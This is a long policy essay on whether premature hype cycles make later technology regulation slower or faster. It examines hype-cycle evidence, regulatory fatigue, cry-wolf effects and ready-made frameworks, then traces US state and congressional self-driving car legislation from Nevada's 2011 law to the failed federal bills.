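# Do Premature Hype Cycles Make Later AI Regulation Slower or Faster?

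## The question and the three possible effects

A hype cycle is a rise in public and investor expectations about a technology, followed by disappointment and sometimes by later success. Lawmakers often first meet a technology during the rise, when its makers say it will arrive within a few years, and they have to decide what to do before anyone knows whether it will. In the early 2010s, for example, companies forecast that the public would be riding in self-driving cars within about five years, and Nevada passed a law for them in 2011. A national bill later passed the House of Representatives but died in the Senate. A driverless taxi service opened to the general public only in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area.

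The long wait could have affected the law in three ways. Legislators could have grown tired of a subject that had taken up their time and produced nothing. They could have stopped believing what people told them about it, including the warnings. Or they could have had usable statutes and drafts ready by the time the cars came. The same effects are possible for drones, cryptocurrency and AI. People who want laws against catastrophic AI risks have to decide how early and how confidently to warn about them.

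### The hype cycle and its critics

Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research and advisory company Gartner, coined the term "hype cycle" in 1995 and drew its curve. A breakthrough or striking demonstration sets off publicity, and expectations climb to the "peak of inflated expectations". Products then disappoint, and interest drops into the "trough of disillusionment". The surviving companies improve their products, and expectations recover more slowly until ordinary use levels off on the "plateau of productivity". *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) explains that the drawing combines a bell curve for the level of hype with an S curve for the maturity of the technology. Gartner says the cycle usually takes three to five years and that some technologies never complete it. At that pace, the cycle outlasts a bill in the US Congress, which dies if it has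 not passed by the end of a two-year term.

The curve is far better known than the evidence for it. Gartner's analysts place each technology on the chart by judgement, after much argument with colleagues, and no formula ties its position to anything outsiders could measure. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, reviewed the company's energy and utilities reports from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies, and checked three of them (tidal power, solar panels, and turning coal into gas before burning it) against counts of news articles and search requests. They strongly criticized the method and asked Gartner to base it on a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and also found inconsistencies.

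Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, reread two decades of Gartner's annual charts for his essay *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of the technologies on the first chart, from 1995, object-oriented programming has become so common that nobody remarks on it, "emergent computing" has vanished from public view, and speech recognition, shown as nearly ready, needed decades more. Mullany found that few technologies go through an identifiable cycle at all, and that Gartner missed most of the important ones early on. Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles* describes how the predictions held up as "Not that well." David Gerard, a blogger hostile to the chart, points out that smartphones appeared on its recovery slope in 2006 without ever having had a peak.

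The best-known figures come from an August 2024 article in The Economist, "Artificial intelligence is losing hype", which traced breakthrough technologies over time. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of them go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough of despondency never recover. If both figures describe the same set of technologies, about half enter the trough, and the rest either succeed without one or never attract much excitement.

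Other evidence supports the curve. Kaivo-Oja (2020), as summarised in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, examined 151 emerging technologies and concluded that most pass through all five stages before they win acceptance. Much probably depends on how loosely researchers define following the curve, and on whether their samples include forgotten technologies. *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference paper, calls the evidence mixed. It presents a simulation in which expectations, media attention and technical progress affect one another, and these interactions produce overshoot, disappointment and recovery without those stages being programmed in. The simulation shows that the pattern is possible, but not that it is common.

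The famous cases in which a technology boomed, crashed and then arrived after all are a minority, so they are a poor guide to what a legislator should expect in the middle of a bust. By The Economist's estimate, a legislator who drops a subject after the crash will be right more often than wrong. Lawmakers also cannot use the curve to predict when a technology will arrive. The criticism does not refute the more modest observation that expectations sometimes run years ahead of a technology and then fall.

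### Promises and warnings

Premature hype means confident claims about when a technology will arrive, or how strong it will be, that turn out to be years too early. These claims are either promises that a benefit is near or warnings that a danger is near. Companies and their investors make most of the promises. Warnings tend to come from researchers, advocacy groups and officials, though in AI the heads of the leading companies have made both.

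The difference matters because a failed promise and a failed warning may damage the credibility of different people. If a car maker promises driverless cars by 2018 and misses the date, a legislator has reason to doubt the car maker. It is much less obvious that the legislator should doubt a safety group that wanted tests before the cars went on sale. The broken promise may even help that group by showing that the company's word is a poor basis for law. A failed warning, by contrast, gives the legislator reason to doubt the safety group itself.

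Promises and warnings about AI are hard to separate in practice, because many warnings assume that a promise will come true. Anyone who warns that AI will soon be able to help build weapons has accepted a forecast that AI will soon be very capable. If the capability comes late, both the promise and the warning fail. Other warnings don't come true because people listened and took precautions. Those warnings deserve no blame, but outsiders can seldom tell them from false alarms.

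### Regulatory fatigue

Regulatory fatigue is lawmakers' declining willingness to work on a subject after earlier work on it achieved little. It starts when a forecast puts a technology on the agenda. Members hold hearings, staff learn the subject, and somebody drafts a bill and calls in favours to advance it. Then the technology fails to arrive, or the bill stalls, and the sponsors have nothing to show voters, so they turn to something else. When the technology finally matures, advocates of regulating it have to win back people who remember the first attempt as a waste of a session.

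The premise that effort is scarce is sound. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* describes how governments, with limited attention and resources, take up only some problems while urgent requests and outside shocks crowd out the rest. But scarcity alone would produce the same inaction without any fatigue. A legislature may neglect drones because a financial crisis has broken out, or reasonably ignore them because there are hardly any. Fatigue requires that the earlier disappointment lower lawmakers' effort *after* the technology has given them a fresh reason to act. If it does, former sponsors should decline to bring their bills back, for example, or members should cite the old failure as a reason not to try. The effect should also fade as members retire, since their replacements did not spend a session on the failed effort.

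### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is people's weaker response to a warning because earlier warnings proved false. It makes people less willing to believe warnings, and it can affect even a legislator who has never spent time on the subject. Someone warns of a danger and gives a date, or lets the audience infer one. When the date passes without incident, listeners trust the source less, and perhaps everyone who sounds like the source. They then demand more proof of a later, better-founded warning, and in the worst case only the disaster itself will convince them.

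A false alarm should reduce trust more when the warning was more confident. Suppose a legislator thinks two advisers are equally likely to be right. One puts the chance of a disaster by a certain year at 90 percent, and the other puts it at zero. If the year ends without a disaster, the legislator's trust in the first adviser should fall from 50 percent to about 9 percent by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. If that adviser had said 10 percent, trust should have fallen only to about 47 percent. Researchers who study storm and disaster alerts have measured whether real audiences make this distinction or simply remember that somebody predicted a disaster.

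### Ready-made frameworks

The last mechanism, a ready-made framework, would make regulation faster. Such a framework is a law, definition, agency power or draft bill made during an early wave and available when the technology matures. An early boom gives officials a reason to do the slow work of legislation. They define terms, argue about which agency should be in charge, and find out what industry will accept. That work survives even though the bust stops the bill. When the technology returns, or an accident makes regulation urgent, lawmakers with weeks to act use the existing text.

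Crisis laws in other fields illustrate the final step. The blogger gabsherm gives three American examples in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*. The 2008 bank rescue passed within days and grew out of a three-page proposal that the Treasury Department had drafted months earlier. The 2022 law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks drew on more than 80 recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public. Surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support went into the PATRIOT Act within weeks of September 11, 2001. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) applies the same idea to AI, urging governments to write "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks before a crisis.

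These examples deserve somewhat less weight because an advocate chose them to make a case, and nobody has counted the existing drafts that went unused when a crisis came. All three also came from inside government, as gabsherm notes, so they are weak evidence of what an outside group can achieve with a model bill. None of the drafts was left over from a hype cycle, so the examples support the claim that old text speeds up new law but not the claim that booms leave useful text behind.

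Political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* offers a theory of why the old text matters. It describes three streams that run more or less independently: problems competing for attention, policy ideas that specialists work on, and politics, such as elections and public mood. Occasionally a policy window opens, giving people a short opportunity to join the three. Those who do are often "policy entrepreneurs" who have spent years promoting a solution and attach it to the problem of the day. The theory's core prediction is that change is more likely when a worked-out proposal meets an open window. Hemesath (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, argues that this prediction rests on too narrow a view of cases where policymakers are deeply unsure of the facts, as they often are with new technologies. Some windows open on a known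 date. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, advised anyone with an AI bill to get ready for the months after the 2026 midterm elections, before the next primaries closed the window. In Kingdon's terms, a hype cycle raises attention and then lowers it, while the drafts it prompted may stay in the stream of ideas. Fatigue and ready-made frameworks can therefore affect the same subject at once.

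Kingdon's framework is popular partly because it is flexible. It is useful for organising an account of a law, but it predicts rather little. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, counts 334 journal articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, and reports earlier reviewers' complaint that scholars use its terms without agreeing on what they mean. Health, governance and the environment account for about two thirds of those applications. Technology is not among the top six fields, and *Looking through a policy window* notes that researchers have rarely used the framework there.

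### Early law and the risk of lock-in

A framework that is ready may still not fit the technology. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life it is easy to change course, but nobody yet knows what harms to guard against. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is part of the economy and change is slow and expensive. Premature hype pushes lawmakers to act early, on forecasts that later prove wrong, so they write rules with even less knowledge than they think they have.

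The result can be lock-in, where an early rule fits the mature technology badly but is hard to change. Dickinson and Frazier's *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025) makes the fullest case that this is the greater danger. They argue that a statute creates routines and compliance businesses, and that the people involved then have a stake in keeping it. Its effects can also spread beyond the state that passed it. California's fire-safety rule for furniture fabric in effect became a national standard and spread flame-retardant chemicals whose toxicity was understood only later. Dickinson and Frazier would prefer to let courts apply ordinary liability law. If legislators insist on a statute, they want a sunset clause, under which the rule lapses unless lawmakers renew it on evidence. Their argument is weakest for harms that courts cannot repair afterwards, and they allow for narrow, temporary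 statutes where a risk is new and systemic. Collingridge concluded from the same dilemma that decisions should be easy to reverse, which would favour some early laws.

### The possibility that hype does not matter

All three mechanisms may be minor. The null hypothesis is that accidents, lobbying, institutions and the technology's progress set the pace of regulation, and that a premature boom changes little. A fatal crash can move a bill that ten years of forecasts could not, and companies with money at stake can stop one. More than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists work on AI, according to gabsherm. Chatham House finds that crises speed up existing legal mandates, forums and emergency procedures but rarely create them from scratch, so the pace of regulation depends heavily on the institutions already in place.

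Comparing places is a partial test of whether hype changes the pace of regulation. The same forecasts about driverless cars reached Arizona, California, Washington and Brussels in the same years. Where these places acted at very different speeds, the forecasts alone cannot explain the difference, and local institutions or events probably can. But hype may also speed up or slow down regulation everywhere at once, which this comparison would miss. The other causes are also not wholly separate from hype, because a boom pays for lobbying.

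### What counts as slower or faster

"Faster" can mean less time until a first law, until a law that fits the technology, or until someone enforces it. The time until a first law is the easiest to find but the most misleading, because it depends on the starting date. Nevada passed its 2011 statute soon after the first forecasts, but about nine years before driverless taxis opened to the public. An early law may be good preparation or a guess that legislators have to rewrite.

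A law fits if its definitions cover the technology that people actually use and its duties fall on whoever controls the risk. That fit can worsen over time. Dickinson and Frazier point to bills that single out the most powerful AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, a threshold that more models cross as computing gets cheaper. Enforcement comes later still, and sometimes never happens. An agency without expert staff can collect audits that it is unable to judge, so Dickinson and Frazier suggest "sunrise" clauses, which delay a law's effective date until the agency is ready. These clauses deliberately lengthen the time to enforcement, so a long delay is not always a sign of fatigue.

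Any count of laws should separate enabling laws, which permit a technology, from restrictive laws, which limit it or impose duties on its makers. Promises mostly produce demand for enabling laws, and their sponsors are companies that can afford to keep asking after a disappointment. Warnings produce demand for restrictive laws. The cry-wolf effect should therefore slow restrictive laws and leave enabling laws nearly untouched, which a combined total would hide. An enabling law can also delay restrictions in every state at once if it contains preemption, a provision by which a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules. Many statutes both enable and restrict, for instance by allowing driverless cars on the road on condition that the operator reports crashes, so each provision needs its own date. Otherwise, a state that legalised the cars and required the reports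 only eight years later would be counted as a quick regulator.

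## Self-driving car laws in the US states

Self-driving cars fall under both federal and state authority, because the federal government regulates vehicle design while the states license drivers and write traffic law. Congress passed no national law on self-driving cars in the years when forecasts were boldest, so the states wrote most of the rules. Their laws differed widely, even though all the states had heard the same promises about the technology.

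### The missed forecasts

Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's self-driving car project, predicted in 2011 that autonomous vehicles would be on the market within five years. *The Promise of the Driverless Future* lists his forecast with three others. Uber expected to have driverless cars throughout major cities by 2020, and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, raised billions of dollars on the promise of a driverless taxi service by 2019. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself across the country within little more than a year. All four deadlines passed without the promised cars. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in 2024.

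People further from the projects made similar forecasts. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, predicted 3.5 million self-driving vehicles on American roads by 2025. *The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) still cited that figure without comment in July 2023. In 2025, companies were running driverless taxis in a handful of cities, nearly all in the southern half of the country.

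Part of the trouble was that "self-driving" covered very different machines. Engineers use a six-step scale from the professional society SAE. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes while a person watches the road. At Level 3, it drives itself, but the person must take over on request. A Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, needs no human driver within a defined area and set of conditions, and Level 5 removes those limits. The Eno Center for Transportation (2017), a Washington think tank, complained that companies predicting imminent sales meant different levels of automation or didn't name one. A legislator could therefore hear much the same forecast from a company planning a freeway driving feature and one planning a driverless taxi, though the two need quite different laws.

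Cautious forecasts were available too. Gartner's 2016 chart placed autonomous vehicles just past the peak of inflated expectations and more than ten years from mainstream use. Its 2018 chart showed Level 4 driving just entering the trough of disillusionment, according to Intelligent Transport's *Warning*. Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar then at Stanford, joked in the Council of State Governments' *Autonomous Vehicle Legislation* (2014) that the cars had been "20 years away since the 1930s". California also required companies to report every time a human took over from a test car. Brookings' *The state of self-driving car laws across the U.S* (2018) calculated that the average levelled off at five takeovers per 1,000 miles from about September 2016. The best companies did much better than the average, but a reader of those reports in 2017 would not have concluded that the industry as a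 whole was about to remove the driver.

### The wave of laws

Nevada's 2011 law required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules for autonomous vehicles on its highways and to create a driver's licence endorsement for their operators. Florida and California followed in 2012. By the end of 2013, Michigan and the District of Columbia also had laws, and another 14 states had considered them.

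Legislators introduced bills on self-driving cars in six states in 2012, nine in 2013 (plus the District), 12 in 2014, 16 in 2015, 20 in 2016 and 33 in 2017, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures reproduced in Coverager's *Driverless Vehicles Enacted Legislation* (2017). States enacted laws later, but at a faster pace. In *Developing Autonomous Vehicle Policy in New Hampshire*, a brief for that state's legislators, Dartmouth undergraduates Libby, Kamath and Rao (2017) counted 26 enacted bills in nine states and the District by January 2017, 17 of them from the 2015–16 session. Ten months later the total had reached 21 states, Stinnesbeck (2017) told Nevada's legislature in *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles*. These totals overstate how much states regulated, because they include laws that only ordered a study. In 2018 the most common subject, with 11 state laws,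 was letting trucks follow each other closely in electronically linked convoys.

States kept passing laws after that, even though expectations had sunk and the cars had not arrived, conditions in which regulatory fatigue should have appeared. In 2019 alone Alabama, Connecticut, Florida, Louisiana and North Dakota passed laws, according to a table in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025). West Virginia passed one in 2022, and in April 2024 Kentucky became the 25th state with a law allowing deployment, meaning ordinary use beyond tests, according to RealClearPolicy's *25 States Have Autonomous Vehicle Laws* (2024), an opinion piece in favour of such laws. Stateline's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules in place* (2025) reported that legislators in 25 states introduced 67 bills in 2025, and that four states and the District of Columbia enacted some.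 Legislators had introduced bills in 33 states in 2017, but by 2025 many states already had a law and less reason to file a bill. Most of these laws enabled the technology and had companies behind them. The record is therefore good evidence that a missed promise does not tire legislators of enabling a technology, but it provides little evidence about whether they would have kept working on restrictions.

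The best-known accident did not interrupt rulemaking either. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. About two weeks later, California went ahead with new rules that let companies monitor test cars remotely instead of putting a safety driver inside.

Legislators acted so early partly because they wanted the jobs. Mike Kowall, the Michigan senator who sponsored the state's 2013 bills, said the aim was "job retention, job creation", and that at least one supplier had considered moving its tests to Nevada, which already had a law. Michigan was home to 330 companies doing automotive research. A state that fears losing an industry has to act before it knows whether the forecast is right, because it may lose the industry if it waits.

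In May 2013 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, recommended that states authorise self-driving cars for testing only. The research organisation RAND wrote in January 2014 that aggressive intervention was premature and would probably do more harm than good, partly because companies could face fifty incompatible sets of rules. In Robohub's *Deploying automated vehicles*, Smith described how public debate instead pushed governments to legalise the cars. Once people believe that "the technology is here", they look for someone to blame for the absence of driverless cars, and governments that have not "legalised" them are an obvious choice. A missed target date can therefore increase demand for an enabling law.

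### What advisers told the states

*Technology Readiness Levels for Policy Making*, a study by Pelaez in press at *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, is the most direct test of whether hype changed official thinking. Pelaez took the readiness scale that engineers use to rate how close an invention is to use and reduced it to four stages: research, development, testing and deployment. He matched each stage with a suitable government response, from watching the technology during research to fully regulating it at deployment. He then sorted 829 recommendations from 62 state-level policy reports on autonomous vehicles.

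In 2014 and 2015, which Pelaez treats as the peak of industry hype, 40 percent of the recommendations were suited to a technology already in deployment, although the cars had not gone beyond limited testing. The share fell to 24 percent in 2016 and 2017. Pelaez concludes that advisers first relied on the industry's optimistic projections and soon formed more realistic views.

The first half of that conclusion is convincing, because advisers had little reason other than the forecasts to write so much about cars that nobody could yet ride in. The learning is harder to interpret. The federal government published guidance in September 2016 on which questions belonged to the states, and state advisers may have followed it without reassessing the technology. A legislative official told Libby and colleagues that Pennsylvania's bills failed mainly because a state task force chose to defer to the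 coming federal guidelines. The later reports may also have come from different states. Whatever the cause, the advice became more sober while the promises were still coming, before Gartner put Level 4 cars in the trough, so a bust was apparently not necessary for that change.

Pelaez also assumes that advice should match the technology's present stage. Supporters of ready-made frameworks would object that advice is meant to prepare states, and that a state that starts writing deployment rules on the day of deployment will be late. On that view, some of the 40 percent was foresight. The later experience of Nevada and Florida helps decide between these readings, because both states put their early ideas into law and then had to deal with the results.

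Legislation rose most steeply as the advice improved. During the drop from 40 to 24 percent, the number of states with bills went from 16 to 33. Advisers and legislators were responding to different things, and only the advisers had the job of judging the state of the technology.

### How the laws spread

Self-driving car laws may have spread because legislators learned from states that had tried them, or because they competed with those states for investment. *Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy* (2024) tried to separate these explanations by comparing states in pairs and interviewing people involved. It reports substantial evidence of learning, through organisations that link state governments and private companies. But learning and competition are difficult to separate in practice. Michigan, for example, studied Nevada's law because it feared losing tests to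 Nevada.

State legislators often copied the wording of their self-driving car bills. Libby and colleagues read all 66 introduced by January 2017. Fifty defined an autonomous vehicle, and 29 of those used language close to a common model. Twenty-one bills in 16 states used almost identical words to protect car makers from lawsuits over cars that somebody else had converted to drive themselves. Car makers had pushed for that clause, though Smith thought it more or less repeated existing law.

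Other states also copied Nevada's early guesses about what to require. Nevada had left the detailed equipment and driver requirements to its motor vehicle department, which could revise them without a vote of the legislature. The next states wrote similar requirements into their statutes, which only the legislature could change. Some of Nevada's ideas did not spread. Six bills in four states would have required a special licence endorsement like Nevada's, but only one became law. New Jersey was still considering such a bill in 2017, when Nevada was preparing to abolish its endorsement.

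### Whether the early laws were needed

*Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States*, published as a short essay (Smith, 2013) and then as a law review article (Smith, 2014), disputes commentators' repeated claim that driverless cars were illegal in all fifty states. Smith thought the states had been solving a problem that hardly existed. He started from the principle that the law permits whatever it does not prohibit, then looked for a prohibition in three places.

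The most awkward law for self-driving cars was the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that requires every vehicle to have a driver who is always able to control it. No state can override a treaty. Smith argued that people can control research cars by starting them, stopping them and stepping in, and that even an empty car would probably satisfy the rule if it drove as safely and lawfully as a human. He also examined federal vehicle regulations and the vehicle codes of the fifty states, and found no law that banned automated driving outright. Nevada, Florida and California had therefore regulated something that was probably already legal, rather than legalising it. Nevada required special registration for the car and its operator, while neighbouring Arizona, where a similar bill had failed, required none.

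Arizona's experience suggests that a technology can arrive without an early enabling law. In 2017 the state still had a governor's order on self-driving cars but no statute. Companies tested there anyway, and the Phoenix area got the country's first driverless taxi service open to the general public.

Smith never claimed that the law was complete, and the best case for legislation builds on his doubts. "Probably legal" gives little assurance to a company about to put an empty car on the road. Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?* quotes him saying that a supportive state will read its existing laws as permitting the cars and a resistant one will read them as prohibiting them. Existing codes also assume a driver. New York, for example, required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel. A statute can specify who receives the ticket when an empty car runs a red light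 and who must stop and give aid after a crash. Libby and colleagues warned that without a statute, New Hampshire's courts would have no guidance after a crash.

States settled who counts as the driver in different ways. Tennessee chose the automated system, while Georgia chose the person who switches the system on, even if that person is far away. An earlier Georgia bill had given the role to the manufacturer, and Smith praised the drafting in Robohub's *Georgia and Virginia legislation for automated driving and delivery robots* (2017). In 2019 a national body that drafts model state laws proposed that a company declare itself to the state as the "automated driving provider" and take on the driver's legal duties.

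All these answers to Smith date from 2017 or later. The laws of 2011 to 2013 generally put a licensed human in charge, which suited the test cars of the time but did not settle the rules for cars with nobody in them. The answers therefore justify the later laws much better than the early ones. Smith had suggested that a state agency watch the technology and tell legislators when it needed a law, and he liked the Florida and Michigan bills for requiring such a report.

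### Rewriting in Nevada and Florida

Nevada changed the basic terms of its self-driving car law twice. The Nevada Legislature's *NRS 482A.020* (2011) defined artificial intelligence as computers and equipment that let a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings", which could describe much besides cars. Legislators added a definition of "autonomous technology" in 2013, and by 2017 the chapter's list of terms no longer included artificial intelligence.

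The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017) then replaced "autonomous technology" with "automated driving system", a term from SAE's scale. It removed the licence endorsement. It also dropped the requirement for a human in the car if the vehicle was fully autonomous and could bring itself to a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop, when its system failed. This time the bill let the motor vehicle department adopt later versions of SAE's definitions by regulation, so that a change in vocabulary would not require another act.

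The bill also removed the department's duties to set minimum safety standards and to confine tests to particular areas, and it barred the department from adding requirements of its own. In return, companies had to report any test crash that injured someone or did more than $750 of damage, and the department could fine offenders up to $2,500. Nevada added this crash-reporting duty to the statute six years after it authorized the cars.

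Florida passed three versions of its autonomous vehicle law in seven years. The 2012 act allowed the vehicles and set testing rules, including an operator in the driver's seat and $5 million of insurance. In 2016 legislators deleted the testing rules and the backup driver requirement, but the law still treated a licensed individual as the operator, which did not suit a taxi carrying only a passenger. The 2019 revision, which the Florida House of Representatives' *CS/HB 311 Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) explains clause by clause, made the automated system the operator, exempted empty cars from driver licensing and set insurance at $1 million. The insurance minimum for privately owned driverless cars expired on schedule at the start of 2024, much as Dickinson and Frazier would later recommend.

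These early drafts did modest harm. Each revision took legislative time, and companies spent some years working under rules that did not suit them. Nevada may also have lost business. About six years after its governor had ridden in Google's car, *Nevada loses its lead in driverless car arena* (Hidalgo and Richardson) described the state as catching up with Texas, Michigan and Florida. Michigan had the same experience with its 2013 law, which allowed tests only with a human in the driver's seat. Google had opposed the bill because it left out use by consumers, and Smith took this omission to mean another round of legislation later. The state found the law too restrictive and replaced it in 2016.

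This is a mild form of lock-in, since all three states changed their laws within a few years. They did so because companies asked for the changes. Florida's House approved the first version 112–0 and the last 110–0. Provisions that trouble people with less influence may be harder to remove, and the most likely example is preemption of local rules. Nevada in 2017 and Florida in 2019 both barred local governments from taxing self-driving cars or imposing requirements on them. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reprints a table from about mid-2023 that lists 17 states that do the same. The table omits Nevada, which brings the total to 18.

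Companies had a fair argument for preemption, because a taxi company that operates across a dozen suburbs cannot easily follow a dozen sets of rules. But most of the problems robotaxis cause fall on cities, which have to deal with crowded kerbs, extra traffic and cars that get in the way of fire engines. Nobody could measure those problems in 2017, so the states that barred city rules relied on forecasts. Cities in those states that now want a say in how robotaxis operate must first persuade the state legislature.

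### Texas and three northern states

Texas passed its law in 2017, at the height of the wave. The law allowed vehicles to operate with nobody aboard, required no licensed operator and barred cities from adding their own rules. Under it, companies began running robotaxis in Austin and driverless trucks in the state, and announced plans for Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. In 2025 the legislature tightened the rules, requiring companies from 2026 to get state authorisation before running commercial vehicles without a human driver.

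New York, Massachusetts and Illinois heard the same forecasts. In mid-2023 they allowed only testing, with a licensed operator in the vehicle. In 2026, drivers and taxi interests organised against proposals in these states to go further.

An early start does not explain the difference. In Coverager's 2017 list, New York was already among the 15 states with a law, and Texas was not. The District of Columbia was one of the first five jurisdictions to legislate, and its law even contemplated use by consumers. Yet the District still allowed only testing when Buckley and colleagues reported to its transport department in April 2026, and several companies were waiting for permission to do more. Passing a law early therefore does not guarantee a usable framework when the technology arrives. Texas had one because its law covered cars with no one inside.

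The companies may have produced the pattern themselves by choosing friendly states and lobbying them, and much of the record fits this explanation. Florida Trend reported that a Florida legislator wrote the 2016 bill with Audi and Google. At a Stanford panel on how Nevada's law came about, moderated by Smith (*How an (Autonomous Driving) Bill Becomes Law (Video)*), Google's legal director appeared with the chair of the legislative committee and two heads of the motor vehicle department. Kowall recalled that in Michigan, Google disliked one amendment and General Motors another, and that Ford, Chrysler and the suppliers then wanted their own changes. Mallinson and colleagues describe this as a general strategy, in which a young company settles where the rules suit it and then presses other places to follow.

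Lobbying explains the wording of the laws better than it explains where the cars are. California has some of the strictest rules in the country, with permits for each stage of testing, $5 million of insurance and mandatory crash reports, yet companies run robotaxis in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Arizona had almost no rules and got robotaxis first. Both states have a legal way to carry passengers without a driver, and these cities have mild winters, which are easier on a car's sensors. New York, Massachusetts and Illinois had no such legal route and have hard winters. A company choosing on climate and market alone would probably have started in much the same cities. It would then have lobbied hardest where it wanted to operate, so friendly laws are partly a result of where companies chose to go.

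Texas also tightened its rules, eight years after it passed a law allowing self-driving cars, when Texans could see them on the road. This shows that an early enabling law need not prevent later restrictions, even where the industry is well established and the politics favour business. Conservatives in the state were uneasy too: the Texas Public Policy Foundation (2024), an influential think tank there, welcomed the technology's benefits but considered it a challenge to "human liberty, dignity, and individual autonomy".

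The timing may also have determined who objected. In 2017 taxi drivers in Houston or Chicago had little reason to lobby against robotaxis, which did not yet exist. By 2026 drivers in New York, Boston and Chicago could see robotaxis operating in other cities, and they organised. If timing had this effect, premature hype helped enabling laws pass by bringing them to a vote before the people they threatened saw a reason to object. Florida's unanimous votes are consistent with this. But drivers and their unions are also stronger in New York, Massachusetts and Illinois than in Texas, and they might have fought just as hard in 2017 if a bill like the Texas one had come up.

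## Self-driving car bills in Congress

By the time Congress seriously took up self-driving cars, about 20 states had laws on them. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote, which leaves no count and usually means few members object. Two months later the Senate Commerce Committee approved its own version, the AV START Act, but the full Senate never voted on it. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law setting rules for self-driving cars.

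Members of Congress had heard the same forecasts as state legislators, but they had less reason to hurry because they were not competing with neighbours for test sites and jobs. The industry also needed Congress less than it seemed to, because American car makers certify for themselves that new models meet federal safety standards. A company could therefore put a computer in charge of a car with a steering wheel and pedals without asking for federal approval. The bills mattered mostly to companies that wanted to leave out those controls or to have one set of national rules instead of separate state rules.

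### What the bills would have changed

Federal standards are written for cars with human drivers and require, for instance, a brake worked by hand or foot. A company that wants to build a car without such a brake must ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. The House bill would have raised that limit to 25,000 per maker in the first year and 100,000 by the third. The Senate bill would have set a lower limit at first but eventually let each company sell more than 80,000 a year, according to *Self-Driving Bill Hits Dead End In U.S. Senate* (Laing, 2018).

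Both bills would also have made companies send NHTSA written safety reports on subjects such as crash protection and resistance to hacking. Neither would have let the agency delay a car's release while it reviewed the report.

The third change was preemption. The law firm Steptoe's *Senate Commerce Science and Transportation Committees AV START Act Advances* explains that both bills kept the existing division of federal and state authority and added an express ban on state rules in certain areas. That division is hard to apply to a self-driving car. A rule about stopping for school buses could be a traffic law, which a state may pass, or a vehicle performance standard, which it may not. NHTSA had no standards for how an automated car should drive, so the bills might have left such behavior unregulated for some years.

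### What stopped the Senate bill

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe in March 2018 is an obvious possible reason the bill stalled. Morning Consult's *Self-Driving Legislation Sputters in 2018, and 2019 Prospects Aren't Much Better* (2018) recounted that police called the crash "entirely avoidable" and alleged that the safety driver may have been watching a video. *Reason* magazine reported that the crash made cautious senators warier and strengthened the bill's critics.

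But opposition to the bill began before the crash. Senator Dianne Feinstein of California, whose state had rules that the bill would have overridden, said in December 2017 that she was "strongly opposed to it". After the March crash, she and four other Democrats used holds to keep the bill off the Senate floor. A hold is a senator's notice that they will object to passing a bill by unanimous consent, which forces the leadership to bargain or use scarce floor time. The Tempe crash probably made the five senators less willing to bargain.

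Morning Consult reported that the Democrats who placed holds on the bill feared it would preempt state and local safety rules "indefinitely", even if no federal standards replaced them. *Senate Bill to Regulate Self-Driving Cars Dead for Now* (Dodge, 2018) listed privacy, safety and preemption as the unresolved objections. Companies' contracts often send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and trial lawyers wanted the bill to forbid this for self-driving cars. These demands had little to do with inattentive test drivers.

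A compromise on arbitration nearly produced a deal in December 2018. Courtney's *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support* reports that Senate staff circulated a draft limiting forced arbitration for people injured or killed by an automated vehicle. On a Monday the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' group, said it could support that language, but by Friday it had read the rest of the draft and opposed it. The bill's lead sponsor, Republican John Thune, called the lawyers a "big part of the equation" for winning Democratic votes. Thune had hoped to attach the bill to a year-end spending measure, but the Senate passed that measure without it, and Congress then got stuck on money for President Trump's border wall. On December 19, Thune said the bill was dead.

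None of this was regulatory fatigue. Competition for floor time hurts every bill, and Thune's side was still rewriting the text in the last month. The sponsors also kept trying afterwards. JD Supra's *Congressional Update on AVs* describes members of both parties and both chambers working on a new version in 2019 and running into the same disputes. Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, introduced similar bills in 2020 and 2021, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). A House subcommittee held a hearing on new drafts in 2023.

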